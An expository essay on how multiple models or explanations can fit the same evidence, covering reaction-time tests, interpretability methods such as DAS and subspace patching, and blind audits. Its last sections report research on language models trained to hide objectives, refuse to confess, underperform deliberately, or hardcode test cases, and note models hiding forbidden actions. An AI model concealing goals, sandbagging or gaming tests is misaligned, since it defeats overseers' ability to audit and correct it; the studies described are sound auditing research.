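Estimates of an interaction are noisy because they combine the errors of four averages. If individual reaction times have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds and each condition has 100 trials, the standard error of the interaction is 40 milliseconds. A true interaction of −50 milliseconds would then be statistically significant in only about 24% of experiments, and in the rest a researcher could easily mistake the parallel process for a serial one. With 400 trials per condition the figure rises to about 71%, and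 with 1,000 to about 98%. Townsend notes that several studies reporting additive effects may have had too little statistical power. Simulating an experiment in advance would reveal low power.

### When selective influence fails

The test depends on **selective influence**, the assumption that each factor changes the duration of only one subprocess. Without it, a serial process can produce any of the three results. Suppose that when both items are hard to see, participants make an extra effort that saves 50 milliseconds. The serial process then takes 550 milliseconds instead of 600, so the interaction is −50, the same as for the parallel process in which both subprocesses must finish.

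The opposite error is also possible, because the shared-rate parallel process that mimics a serial one in Sternberg's task also mimics one here. While A and B are both unfinished, each runs at half speed. When one finishes, the other continues at full speed. No capacity is wasted, so the total time is always the sum of the times that A and B would need alone. The averages are 200, 400 and 600 milliseconds, and the interaction is zero. Selective influence fails because slowing A also delays when B can run at full speed.

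Researchers can check part of the assumption by confirming that each factor clearly slows responses on its own, since a factor with no effect cannot interact with anything. But they can't tell from average reaction times alone which subprocess a factor has slowed, so Townsend recommends combining several tests that rest on different assumptions.

In one type of experiment used to distinguish serial from parallel processing, every item on the screen is a target and participants respond as soon as they find one. A serial process takes 100 milliseconds on average however many targets there are, because it only has to finish the first item. A parallel process that handles each item at a separate rate of 10 per second takes only 25 milliseconds on average with four targets. Experiments of this kind have mostly supported parallel processing. But they would not distinguish a serial process from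 a parallel one whose items share a total rate of 10 per second, because the shared-rate process also takes 100 milliseconds on average to finish its first item.

Interrupting participants before they finish could help show whether they process items serially or in parallel. If the items consist of several features, a serial process leaves at most one item partly processed, while a parallel process can leave several. People who have registered only some features of a letter are likely to confuse it with similar letters, so partly processed items should show up in their errors. Researchers can also ask for a second guess about each item and analyse how often it is correct. However, these methods can't distinguish a parallel process from one that switches rapidly between items, since both can leave several items partly processed.

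The answer may also change with the task. Experiments with a different method compared reaction times under three response rules, and people seemed to process simple patterns in parallel and more complex ones serially. Townsend therefore expects most answers to be local, meaning they apply to a particular task and may not carry over to a slightly different one.

### Choosing an experiment that separates the models

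Researchers who know what their candidate models predict can calculate in advance which trials would distinguish them best. **Adaptive design optimisation** repeats this calculation during the experiment:

1. Assign a probability to each model and to its possible parameter values.
2. For every trial the experimenter could run, calculate how likely each outcome is under each model.
3. Run the trial with the highest expected information.
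4. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule and go back to step 2.

The expected information from a trial d is

U(d) = Σₘ P(m) Σᵧ P(y | m, d) · log₂[P(y | m, d) / P(y | d)]

where m is a model, y is a possible outcome, and P(y | d) is the probability of that outcome averaged over the models. U is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely models.

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two models of forgetting. One predicts that people remember an item after t days with probability (1 + t)^−0.5. The other predicts that the probability halves every three days. Both models start with a probability of 100%, and the researcher can choose when to test a participant's memory.

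| Delay | First model | Halving model | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 71% | 79% | 0.007 bits |
| 3 days | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 8 days | 33% | 16% | 0.031 bits |
| 24 days | 20% | 0.4% | 0.096 bits |

A test after three days would be useless for telling the two models apart, even with thousands of participants. A test after 24 days is about 13 times as informative as a test after one day. If a participant remembers the item after 24 days, the probability of the first model rises from 50% to 98%. If the participant has forgotten it, which is likely under both models, the probability falls only to 45%.

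In a real experiment, the researcher doesn't know the parameter values in advance. Someone who forgets faster needs shorter delays, and the procedure can estimate how fast a person forgets from their early answers and adjust the delays in later trials.

The procedure selects trials that separate the candidate models, so if none of the candidates is right, it may leave out the trials that would show this. It also selects only from the trials and measurements that the researcher has included, so the researcher has to think of any new ones. For example, U is zero for the serial and shared-rate processes at every list length in Sternberg's task, but it can rise above zero if the researcher adds interrupted trials and records which items people confuse.

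An experiment that cannot separate two equivalent models can still rule out others. Sternberg's straight line ruled out parallel processes with unlimited capacity, so the surviving models all have limited capacity. Anderson makes a similar point about theories of imagery, which is that a false prediction from one model also refutes every model equivalent to it.

Mechanisms that behave the same way in one experiment can still differ. Townsend notes that for some experiments, the mathematical description of serial processes includes the description of parallel processes as a special case. A physical parallel machine, whether made of gears or neurons, would still do several things at once, unlike a serial one.

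## When several explanations of one network pass the same tests

Anderson thought only decisive physiological data could show whether mental images resemble pictures. Researchers who study neural networks have the equivalent of such data, since they can read and change every activation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this access is enough to single out one explanation. They trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and count how many passed the field's usual tests.

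A network built by hand shows how more than one can pass. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄

The network's answer is 1 if the output is above 0.5.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
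| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network runs two algorithms and adds their results. Neurons h₁ and h₂ compute "at least one, but not both", while h₃ and h₄ compute "the first without the second, or the second without the first". If a researcher deletes either pair, the remaining pair still gets every answer right.

Single neurons can be ambiguous too. The values of h₁ are 0, 1 and 2. With a boundary between 0 and 1, the neuron represents "at least one input is on", and with a boundary between 1 and 2, it represents "both are on". In the circuit of h₁ and h₂, the next layer rules out the second reading, because neither neuron would then distinguish the inputs 0, 0 and 0, 1, which need different answers. In larger circuits, several readings can be consistent with the next layer.

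### Four questions about one network

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two research strategies. Researchers who start by looking for a circuit have to decide which circuit is right and how to interpret its neurons. Those who start with a candidate algorithm have to decide which algorithm is right and where the network implements it.

Their XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that made no errors. For each of these, they assigned logic gates to the neurons layer by layer and kept every assignment consistent with the activations. They then searched all groups of neurons for the variables of two candidate algorithms and kept every mapping with an IIA of 1, unless it was contained in another such mapping.

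| Question | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which circuit? | 85 circuits with perfect accuracy |
| Which reading of the circuit? | 535.8 consistent readings per circuit on average |
| Which algorithm? | Both candidates fitted perfectly |
| Which location? | 159 perfect minimal mappings for the two algorithms |

The circuits and their readings alone give 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

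Swapping activations is a stricter test than deleting components. Suppose a researcher claims that the hand-built network computes "at least one, but not both" and that h₁ holds the "at least one" part. The researcher runs the network on 0, 1 but replaces the value of h₁ with its value from a run on 0, 0. Under the claimed algorithm, the answer should change to 0, but the network still outputs 1 because h₄ is active. The swap reveals the second mechanism, which deletion had hidden. But all 159 mappings had passed every swap.

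When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations, among networks where the search found any, rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit with one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations significantly, but only up to four gates.

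These counts are lower bounds in some respects. Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits in these larger experiments and considered no gates spread over several neurons when interpreting a circuit. But the counts exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits can differ by one superfluous connection, and two readings of h₁ can both be partly right because the neuron carries the sum of the inputs. XOR also has only four inputs (apart from added noise), so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail.

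It is unclear how much of this ambiguity remains in a language model. The experiment with several gates suggests that a network that has to do many things with the same neurons may have less room for redundant mechanisms. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation.

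### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Méloux and colleagues looked for variables only in groups of whole neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if researchers may use any invertible alignment map that works on one layer at a time. Such a map, φ, converts a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates and assigns some of these to the algorithm's variables. To swap a variable, researchers convert the activations of two runs into the new coordinates, copy the variable's coordinates from one run to the other, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹.

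Sutter and colleagues proved that for any network and any algorithm, there is a map with which every such swap has the effect the algorithm predicts. The proof requires five assumptions:

- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can number all possible texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would make the network give any particular answer.
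- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second if their activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail in theory, because a language model may be unable to rank some words first, but this seems rare in practice.

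The idea of the proof is that there are far more real numbers than possible inputs, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the map:

1. Choose φ so that each coordinate is a code number for the layer's entire activation. Every coordinate then identifies the input, and a lookup table can translate it into the value of any variable.
2. Swap a coordinate between two runs. This usually produces a combination of code numbers that never occurs when the network runs normally, so φ⁻¹ can send it anywhere.
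3. Send it to an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that there are such activations, and there are enough of them for every new combination to have its own.
4. Repeat this for each layer. The spare coordinates preserve the values of earlier variables for later layers.

In the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, one hypothesis is that the network computes X + Y first. Swapping X + Y from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3 should then change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. Under a rival hypothesis, the network keeps X separate until the end, so swapping X should change the output to 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. One map sends the mixed code numbers to an activation for which the network outputs 12, and another map sends them to an activation for which it outputs 9. Both hypotheses therefore reach an IIA of 1, as long as the network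 keeps its inputs distinct and can output both numbers.

Anderson's argument about mental images uses a similar construction. A second theory can imitate a first by translating its own states with f⁻¹, applying the first theory's process and translating the result back. A swap through φ has the same three steps, and in both cases the imitation is possible because we can choose the translation.

But Anderson's f pairs the states of two theories, so the imitation goes through the same stages as the original. With φ, the algorithm's stages need not correspond to anything the network does, because the mathematician already knows the algorithm's answers when choosing the map. Anderson also assumed that a system could compute the reverse translation, whereas Sutter and colleagues prove only that a map exists, not that anyone could compute it or learn it from data.

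The two results also concern different evidence. Anderson's argument covered only behaviour, whereas Sutter and colleagues allow complete access to the network and every swap its inputs can produce. They find that even this evidence can't single out one explanation unless researchers also restrict the map.

### Perfect scores in random networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three types of map to see whether such maps can be learned in practice. Identity maps leave the neurons as they are, linear maps rotate or reflect the space of activations, and nonlinear maps are invertible neural networks. They trained the linear and nonlinear maps with **distributed alignment search (DAS)**, which adjusts a map by gradient descent until swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

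One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the IIA for two plausible algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that their variables are only in the earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. It was even above 80% in networks with random weights.

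A third algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step, stayed at about 50% with all the maps, which is what guessing would give on a task with two answers. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a network that meets its assumptions, so the training had failed to find it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear maps were too small. In practice, a flexible map does not make every algorithm fit.

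The other main experiment used indirect object identification and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The map probably learned the task itself. A random network still produces different activations for different sentences, and a powerful map can use them to compute the right name and then set the activations so that the network outputs it.

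This control is more damaging than the similar one for sparse autoencoders, because a sparse autoencoder may describe a random network correctly. A random network does not solve indirect object identification by any algorithm, so an IIA of 100% is wrong as a description of what it computes.

### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, as most studies already do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives some reasons for this restriction. If information is linearly available in one layer, later layers can probably use it easily. Researchers have also used linear maps to find variables in many tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly.

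That last point is weaker than it sounds, because researchers who search with linear maps will mostly find linear variables. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use nonlinear representations, so not all neural networks represent variables linearly. The best evidence for allowing only linear maps may come from Sutter and colleagues. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's IIA rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the largest nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start. But linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task.

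Under an even stricter rule, researchers would use no rotation and look for variables only in the neurons themselves. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata defends a working hypothesis that would support this rule. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that ordinary improvements in architecture raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of an image model from almost none to 99–100%. If he is right about language models too, the choice of map will matter much less. However, an easily interpretable neuron need not play the causal role that an algorithm assigns to it. In the task with two pairs of objects, earlier researchers could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons, although a rotation was enough to reveal it.

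Neither rule guarantees a unique explanation. The 159 mappings in the XOR network all used whole neurons, so a researcher who allowed no rotation would still have had to choose among them. Restricting the map can rule out the absurd alignments of Sutter and colleagues, but it may not show which of the remaining alignments is right.

Researchers could report how accuracy changes with the map's complexity instead of choosing one type of map. In the 410-million-parameter model, a nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and the linear map came close only at the end. The pattern across maps therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one, even though the best score doesn't.

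Nobody has a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes and proposed several measures of complexity, but didn't agree on one. They can avoid choosing a trade-off by comparing the accuracy-complexity curve with that of a random network, as in the null controls for sparse autoencoders. This comparison shows whether training made the algorithm easier to find, but it can't show that the network uses the algorithm.

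### Requiring the explanation to generalise

A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences that used a different set of names from the training sentences, the IIA was low. This is good evidence that the perfect scores did not come from a general mechanism. However, the maps had passed an ordinary test on new sentences, so the test has to be demanding enough to reveal the problem.

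Geiger and colleagues answer the theorem mainly by appealing to generalisation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some invertible map aligns the two, because such a map lets researchers control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation.

They illustrate this with two circuits for the task with pairs of objects. In the simpler one, B₁ records whether the first pair matches, B₂ records whether the second pair does, and the output is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal. In the other circuit, D₁ also records whether the first pair matches, but D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal still gives B₂, so an invertible map connects the two circuits.

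Interventions on the second circuit are awkward, though. To make it act as if the first pair matched, one has to set D₁ to "yes" and also replace the function that computes D₂ with one that depends only on the second pair. Someone therefore has some reason to reject the simple circuit as a description of this one, and Geiger and colleagues explain why in terms of what each description predicts. If a child compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces in the second pair. The awkward alignment gives no reason to expect that success.

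They also cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task where other prediction methods could fail. This is the right kind of evidence because it tests a prediction the map was not trained to make. But several explanations can still pass such a test. All the explanations of the XOR network cover all four inputs, so researchers have almost nothing new to predict unless they change the network or train it further.

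Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement, taken from the theory of causal abstraction, that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. This would help with the hand-built network, because a researcher could not ignore h₃ and h₄. It would probably not rule out Sutter and colleagues' construction. Swapping the spare coordinates as well would produce more new combinations of code numbers, but there would still be enough activations to match each combination with a suitable one, at least when the assigned variables contain everything the algorithm needs.

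### The dispute over subspace patching

The hardest case for these proposals involves an extremely simple linear map. In **subspace patching**, researchers copy part of a layer's state from one run to another, often the part along a single direction. If the output changes as expected, they usually conclude that the direction represents the variable. Makelov and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that this inference can fail.

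Suppose a state has two coordinates. Changing the input moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but the output depends only on the second coordinate. Makelov and colleagues would call the first coordinate disconnected, because it doesn't affect the output, and the second dormant, because the input doesn't change it. Copying the whole state from the run with the changed input into the original run has no effect on the output, since the second coordinate is 0 in both runs.

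Now suppose the researcher patches only along the diagonal. The component of the change (1, 0) along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5), so the patched state is (0.5, 0.5) and the output changes by 0.5. The diagonal direction seems to carry the variable, although this part of the network normally transmits no information about the variable to the output.

According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method and depend on how one defines causality. Méloux and colleagues report a further argument, that DAS explanations remain useful because they let researchers predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues consider the debate resolved once each side says what it wants from an explanation.

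That resolves only part of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues can be right that the diagonal gives control over the output even if, as Makelov and colleagues argue, the network doesn't normally use it. But whether the network uses it is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on the researcher's goals.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose copying the whole state as a reference, because this involves no training and transfers only what the network itself computed. If the change in the state is Δ and the output's sensitivity to each coordinate is w, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by approximately

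e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

Copying the whole state changes it by w · Δ. The largest effect of any single direction is (w · Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)/2, which is greater than the effect of the whole unless w and Δ point in the same direction. For Δ = (1, 0), the formulas give these effects:

| What the output depends on | Whole state | Direction of the input's change | Best single direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate only, w = (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
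| Both coordinates equally, w = (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.21 |

The effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the second row, the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. A larger effect therefore doesn't mean the method has isolated the variable more cleanly.

This happens often in real language models. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of copying the whole state. In one film review task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, using DAS to shift the last state before the output along a single direction changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input. Deeper inside the networks, DAS often showed effects where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

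Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, and changed nothing else, most of the excess disappeared. The evidence is strong because they repeated the comparison in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Most of the earlier proposals would not have caught the problem. The map is linear and uses a single direction, which is about as simple as a map can be. The excess effect also generalises, at least to new examples of the same kind. In a typical case with Llama-3.2-3B, the learned direction had a larger effect on all 100 test pairs than replacing the input did.

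Copying the whole state at one place can miss a part of the mechanism that has a backup elsewhere in the network, just as testing edges one at a time can. Tanyel and Ayvaz reduce this risk by also replacing each part together with one other region of the same layer and using the larger effect. The comparison still measures only how much information passes through a place, and several variables could explain what that information is.

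### When a useful explanation is enough

Some of the largest interpretability teams now prioritize usefulness. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now focuses on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models think at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

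Lindsey's reasons are practical rather than philosophical. Newer models can reason more without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and people want to know why. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to use it in monitoring, though not yet as a primary defence.

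*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the models for accurate reconstruction but not for true descriptions. In principle, they could therefore develop a code in which a description allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a human reader.

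Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used more than reconstruction to evaluate the tool. When its output suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested without saying so, they checked this with independent methods. They also gave the tool to automated auditors that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these auditors did better than those without it. The researchers knew the right answer in advance, so this is a recovery test of the auditors' conclusion, but it doesn't show that every sentence the tool produces is accurate.

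An explanation that passes the tests may be enough for a monitor. If the monitor only has to raise an alarm, researchers can count its missed cases and false alarms on examples with known answers, and it doesn't matter whether monitors based on two different explanations would raise the same alarms. Similarly, a direction with three times the effect of the whole state may be an excellent way to steer a film review's sentiment, as long as its side effects are acceptable.

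An explanation of why a model did something needs to be true as well as useful. An investigator who says that a model attacked a system because it believed the exercise was a simulation is naming a cause. A rival explanation that predicts the same actions could lead to a different remedy. Lindsey's own list of priorities includes finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, so the shift towards practical goals hasn't removed the need for true explanations of particular events.

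Predicting how a change will affect the network also requires knowing the mechanism, or at least the part of it that the change affects. Either of the two circuits in the hand-built XOR network is enough to predict its answers. But deleting h₁ and h₂ won't remove the network's ability to compute XOR, because h₃ and h₄ still get every answer right.

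## What a successful recovery does not show

Wilson and Collins warn that even successful parameter recovery is a best-case scenario, because the researcher fits the same model that produced the data. Real choices come from a mind, which is probably much more complex than any model a psychologist could write. Model recovery has the same limitation, because every simulated data set comes from one of the candidate models. A confusion matrix therefore doesn't show how the comparison behaves when the true process isn't among the candidates.

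Statisticians call it **misspecification** when none of the candidate models is the true generating mechanism. This is almost certainly the normal case for human behaviour. Model comparison cannot reveal misspecification, because it only ranks the candidates.

### A perfect confusion matrix with the wrong winner

The two forgetting models from the example on experimental design show how this can go wrong. The first model predicts that a person has a 20% chance of remembering an item after 24 days, and the halving model predicts a 0.4% chance. Suppose a researcher tests 100 people at that point. In simulations of this test, about 20 people remember the item under the first model, and rarely more than two do under the halving model. The comparison almost always picks the model that generated the data, so the confusion matrix is nearly perfect.

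Suppose that 40% of people store the item permanently and the rest forget it within a week. If 40 of the 100 remember it, the log-likelihood is −77.8 for the first model and −222.0 for the halving model. The difference of 144 units corresponds to odds of more than 10⁶² to 1 in favor of the first model. The inversion matrix also gives the first model a probability of almost 100%, because it divides all the probability between the two candidates. But the first model is wrong, because it predicts that people will keep forgetting, and nobody forgets after the first week.

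An absolute check would catch this error by comparing the winning model's prediction with the data instead of with its rival's. The first model predicts about 20 people, with a standard deviation of 4, so the observed 40 is five standard deviations too high.

The researcher can turn this check into a rule that can reject both models. For example, the rule could accept the first model if 10 to 30 people remember the item, accept the halving model if at most two do, and reject both otherwise. For data generated by either model, the rule would reject that model in less than 1% of experiments.

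To find out how often the rule detects a missing model, researchers have to simulate data from models they have left out of the comparison. This adds rows to the confusion matrix that have no matching column. If 40% of people store the item permanently, the rule returns "none of these" in about 97% of experiments. If only 20% do, the rule almost never returns that result, because about 20 people remember the item, as the first model predicts. An absolute check can only find errors that affect the data it uses, so the researcher would need another test at a different delay. After 99 days, the first model predicts that 10% of people will remember the item, but 20% still do.

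Wilson and Collins consider the average likelihood per trial to be of limited use as an absolute check on a model. A model that predicted every choice with certainty would score 1, but if people choose partly at random, the best possible score is below 1 by an unknown amount.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Simulated data usually come from models about as simple as the ones the researcher fits. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used a harder test, the MOS 6502, which is the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, so a simulation can reproduce the state of every transistor. Engineers also understand the chip at every level, from single transistors to how it carries out instructions.

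Jonas and Kording treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and recorded its activity as each game started. They then applied standard neuroscience analyses.

| Analysis | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram | Groups of transistors with similar connections, such as those that store a state | The groups looked like different types of transistor, but the chip has only one |
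| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors that all three games need, 1,565 that none needs, and some that only one game needs | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Tuning to screen brightness | A few transistors whose activity depended strongly on the latest pixel's brightness | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
| Correlations | Weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination overall, as in the brain | What the coordination is for |
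| Average activity of regions | Rhythms similar to those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator | It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and linked two parts of the decoder that work independently |
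| Reducing all activity to six signals | Signals that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

The removal experiment is the most relevant to interpretability, because researchers who look for circuits also remove components and see what stops working. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, so even if removing one stops only Donkey Kong from starting, its function is not specific to that game. A different set of games would probably have given a different result.

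Jonas and Kording attribute part of this failure to the choice of behaviour, because starting a game involves many operations at once. If the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, removing transistors might have revealed much more. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using the method with such a broad task than against the method itself.

Jonas and Kording themselves raise the obvious objection that a brain is not a processor. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel on a massive scale and have far more inputs than transistors do. Brains are also highly redundant, and they evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it is small and deterministic, it has one type of component, and an experimenter can record and change everything in it.

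This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover methods that rely on something brains have and the chip lacks. For example, Jonas and Kording concede that studying the tuning of single units may be more justified in the brain because its areas are more modular, though they suspect this modularity may be an illusion. They also didn't score the analyses numerically. They compared the results with what an electrical engineering student knows about processors, which is enough to show that the analyses fell far short but not to rank them.

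### Analysts who do not know the answer

Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked, so they could easily tell which results were misleading. A blind test shows what researchers conclude when they don't know the answer. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) reports a blind test with experts on response time models. A follow-up, *Vision for the blind*, calls it a blinded parameter recovery study. But the data came from real people rather than from any of the models, so the test included misspecification.

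Twenty students judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. Dutilh and colleagues varied three things:

- **ease**, by making 10% or 20% of the dots move together;
- **caution**, by telling participants to be fast or to be accurate;
- **bias**, by making one direction twice as common as the other in some blocks.

From these trials they assembled 14 data sets, each with two conditions that differed in ease, caution, bias, some combination of these, or not at all. For each data set, seventeen teams had to say which condition, if either, was higher in each of the three factors and in non-decision time, which the experiment had not tried to change. Each team gave 56 answers in total.

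No two teams used the same procedure. On average, they got 71% of the answers right, ranging from 62% to 84%. That average is less impressive given that "no difference" was the right answer 29 times out of 56, so a team that always gave this answer would have scored 52%.

The best team used EZ2, a simple method closely related to the EZ diffusion model. Two teams fitted no model and relied on rules of thumb about accuracy and response times. They did as well as the teams that used diffusion models, averaging 74%, although their rules came from years of experience with such models.

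Most of the systematic disagreement was between users of different models. When the instructions changed caution, users of the diffusion model tended to also report a change in non-decision time, and users of the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA) often reported a change in ease of processing. Both count as errors if the instructions affect only caution. But people who want to be accurate may also try harder, which would make processing easier, or double-check their button before pressing it, which would add non-decision time. Dutilh and colleagues therefore scored the answers again under each of these assumptions.

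| Assumed effect of the instructions | Simple diffusion model | Full diffusion model | LBA | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution only | 74% | 73% | 66% | 74% |
| Caution and ease (11 data sets) | 78% | 77% | 76% | 84% |
| Caution and non-decision time | 83% | 78% | 56% | 66% |

The LBA is almost as good as the diffusion models under one assumption about what the instructions changed in participants' minds, and far worse under another. Dutilh and colleagues knew what they had told the participants, but not exactly what effect it had. Most teams also failed to detect bias in three data sets, but there was probably none to detect. In those data sets, the condition meant to induce bias also required participants to be accurate, and a simple check of their responses showed no effect of bias.

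### Blind audits of language models

Researchers can plant a mechanism in a language model more directly than in a person. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to please the reward model (the system that scores answers during training) and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, whose active features pointed to the objective.

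Taylor and colleagues ran another auditing game in 2025, in which access to a model's inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. These games are realistic tests of what an audit can achieve, but they provide little evidence about individual tools. With so few teams, nobody can separate the effect of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer.

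An AI agent can repeat an auditing game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent to compare tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version defers to users even when they are wrong, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

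Four versions of the model have each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The models were then trained not to confess in one of two ways. The milder training only showed them answers that revealed nothing, while the stronger training (KTO) also penalised confessions.

The agent had an ordinary chat interface in every condition and one extra tool in most. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The table shows some of the average success rates.

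| Tool | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose beginning is given, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. The five tools that do, including sparse autoencoders, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and received the milder training against confessing. They made little difference on models trained on conversations that received the milder training. They lowered success by almost 4 percentage points on models that received the stronger training against confessing.

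Sparse autoencoders did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On one model, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two tools that only generate prompts.

Some failures came from how the agent used the evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. A low success rate therefore reflects both the tool and the agent using it.

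A recovery result also applies only to the version of the tool that was tested. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a new honesty direction and a different way to apply it on the models trained on documents. Success rose to 83–91%, compared with 35–39% for the original steering tool and 42–44% without steering. This is strong evidence that activations can help an auditor, at least on models of this kind, and that the first result underestimated what steering can do.

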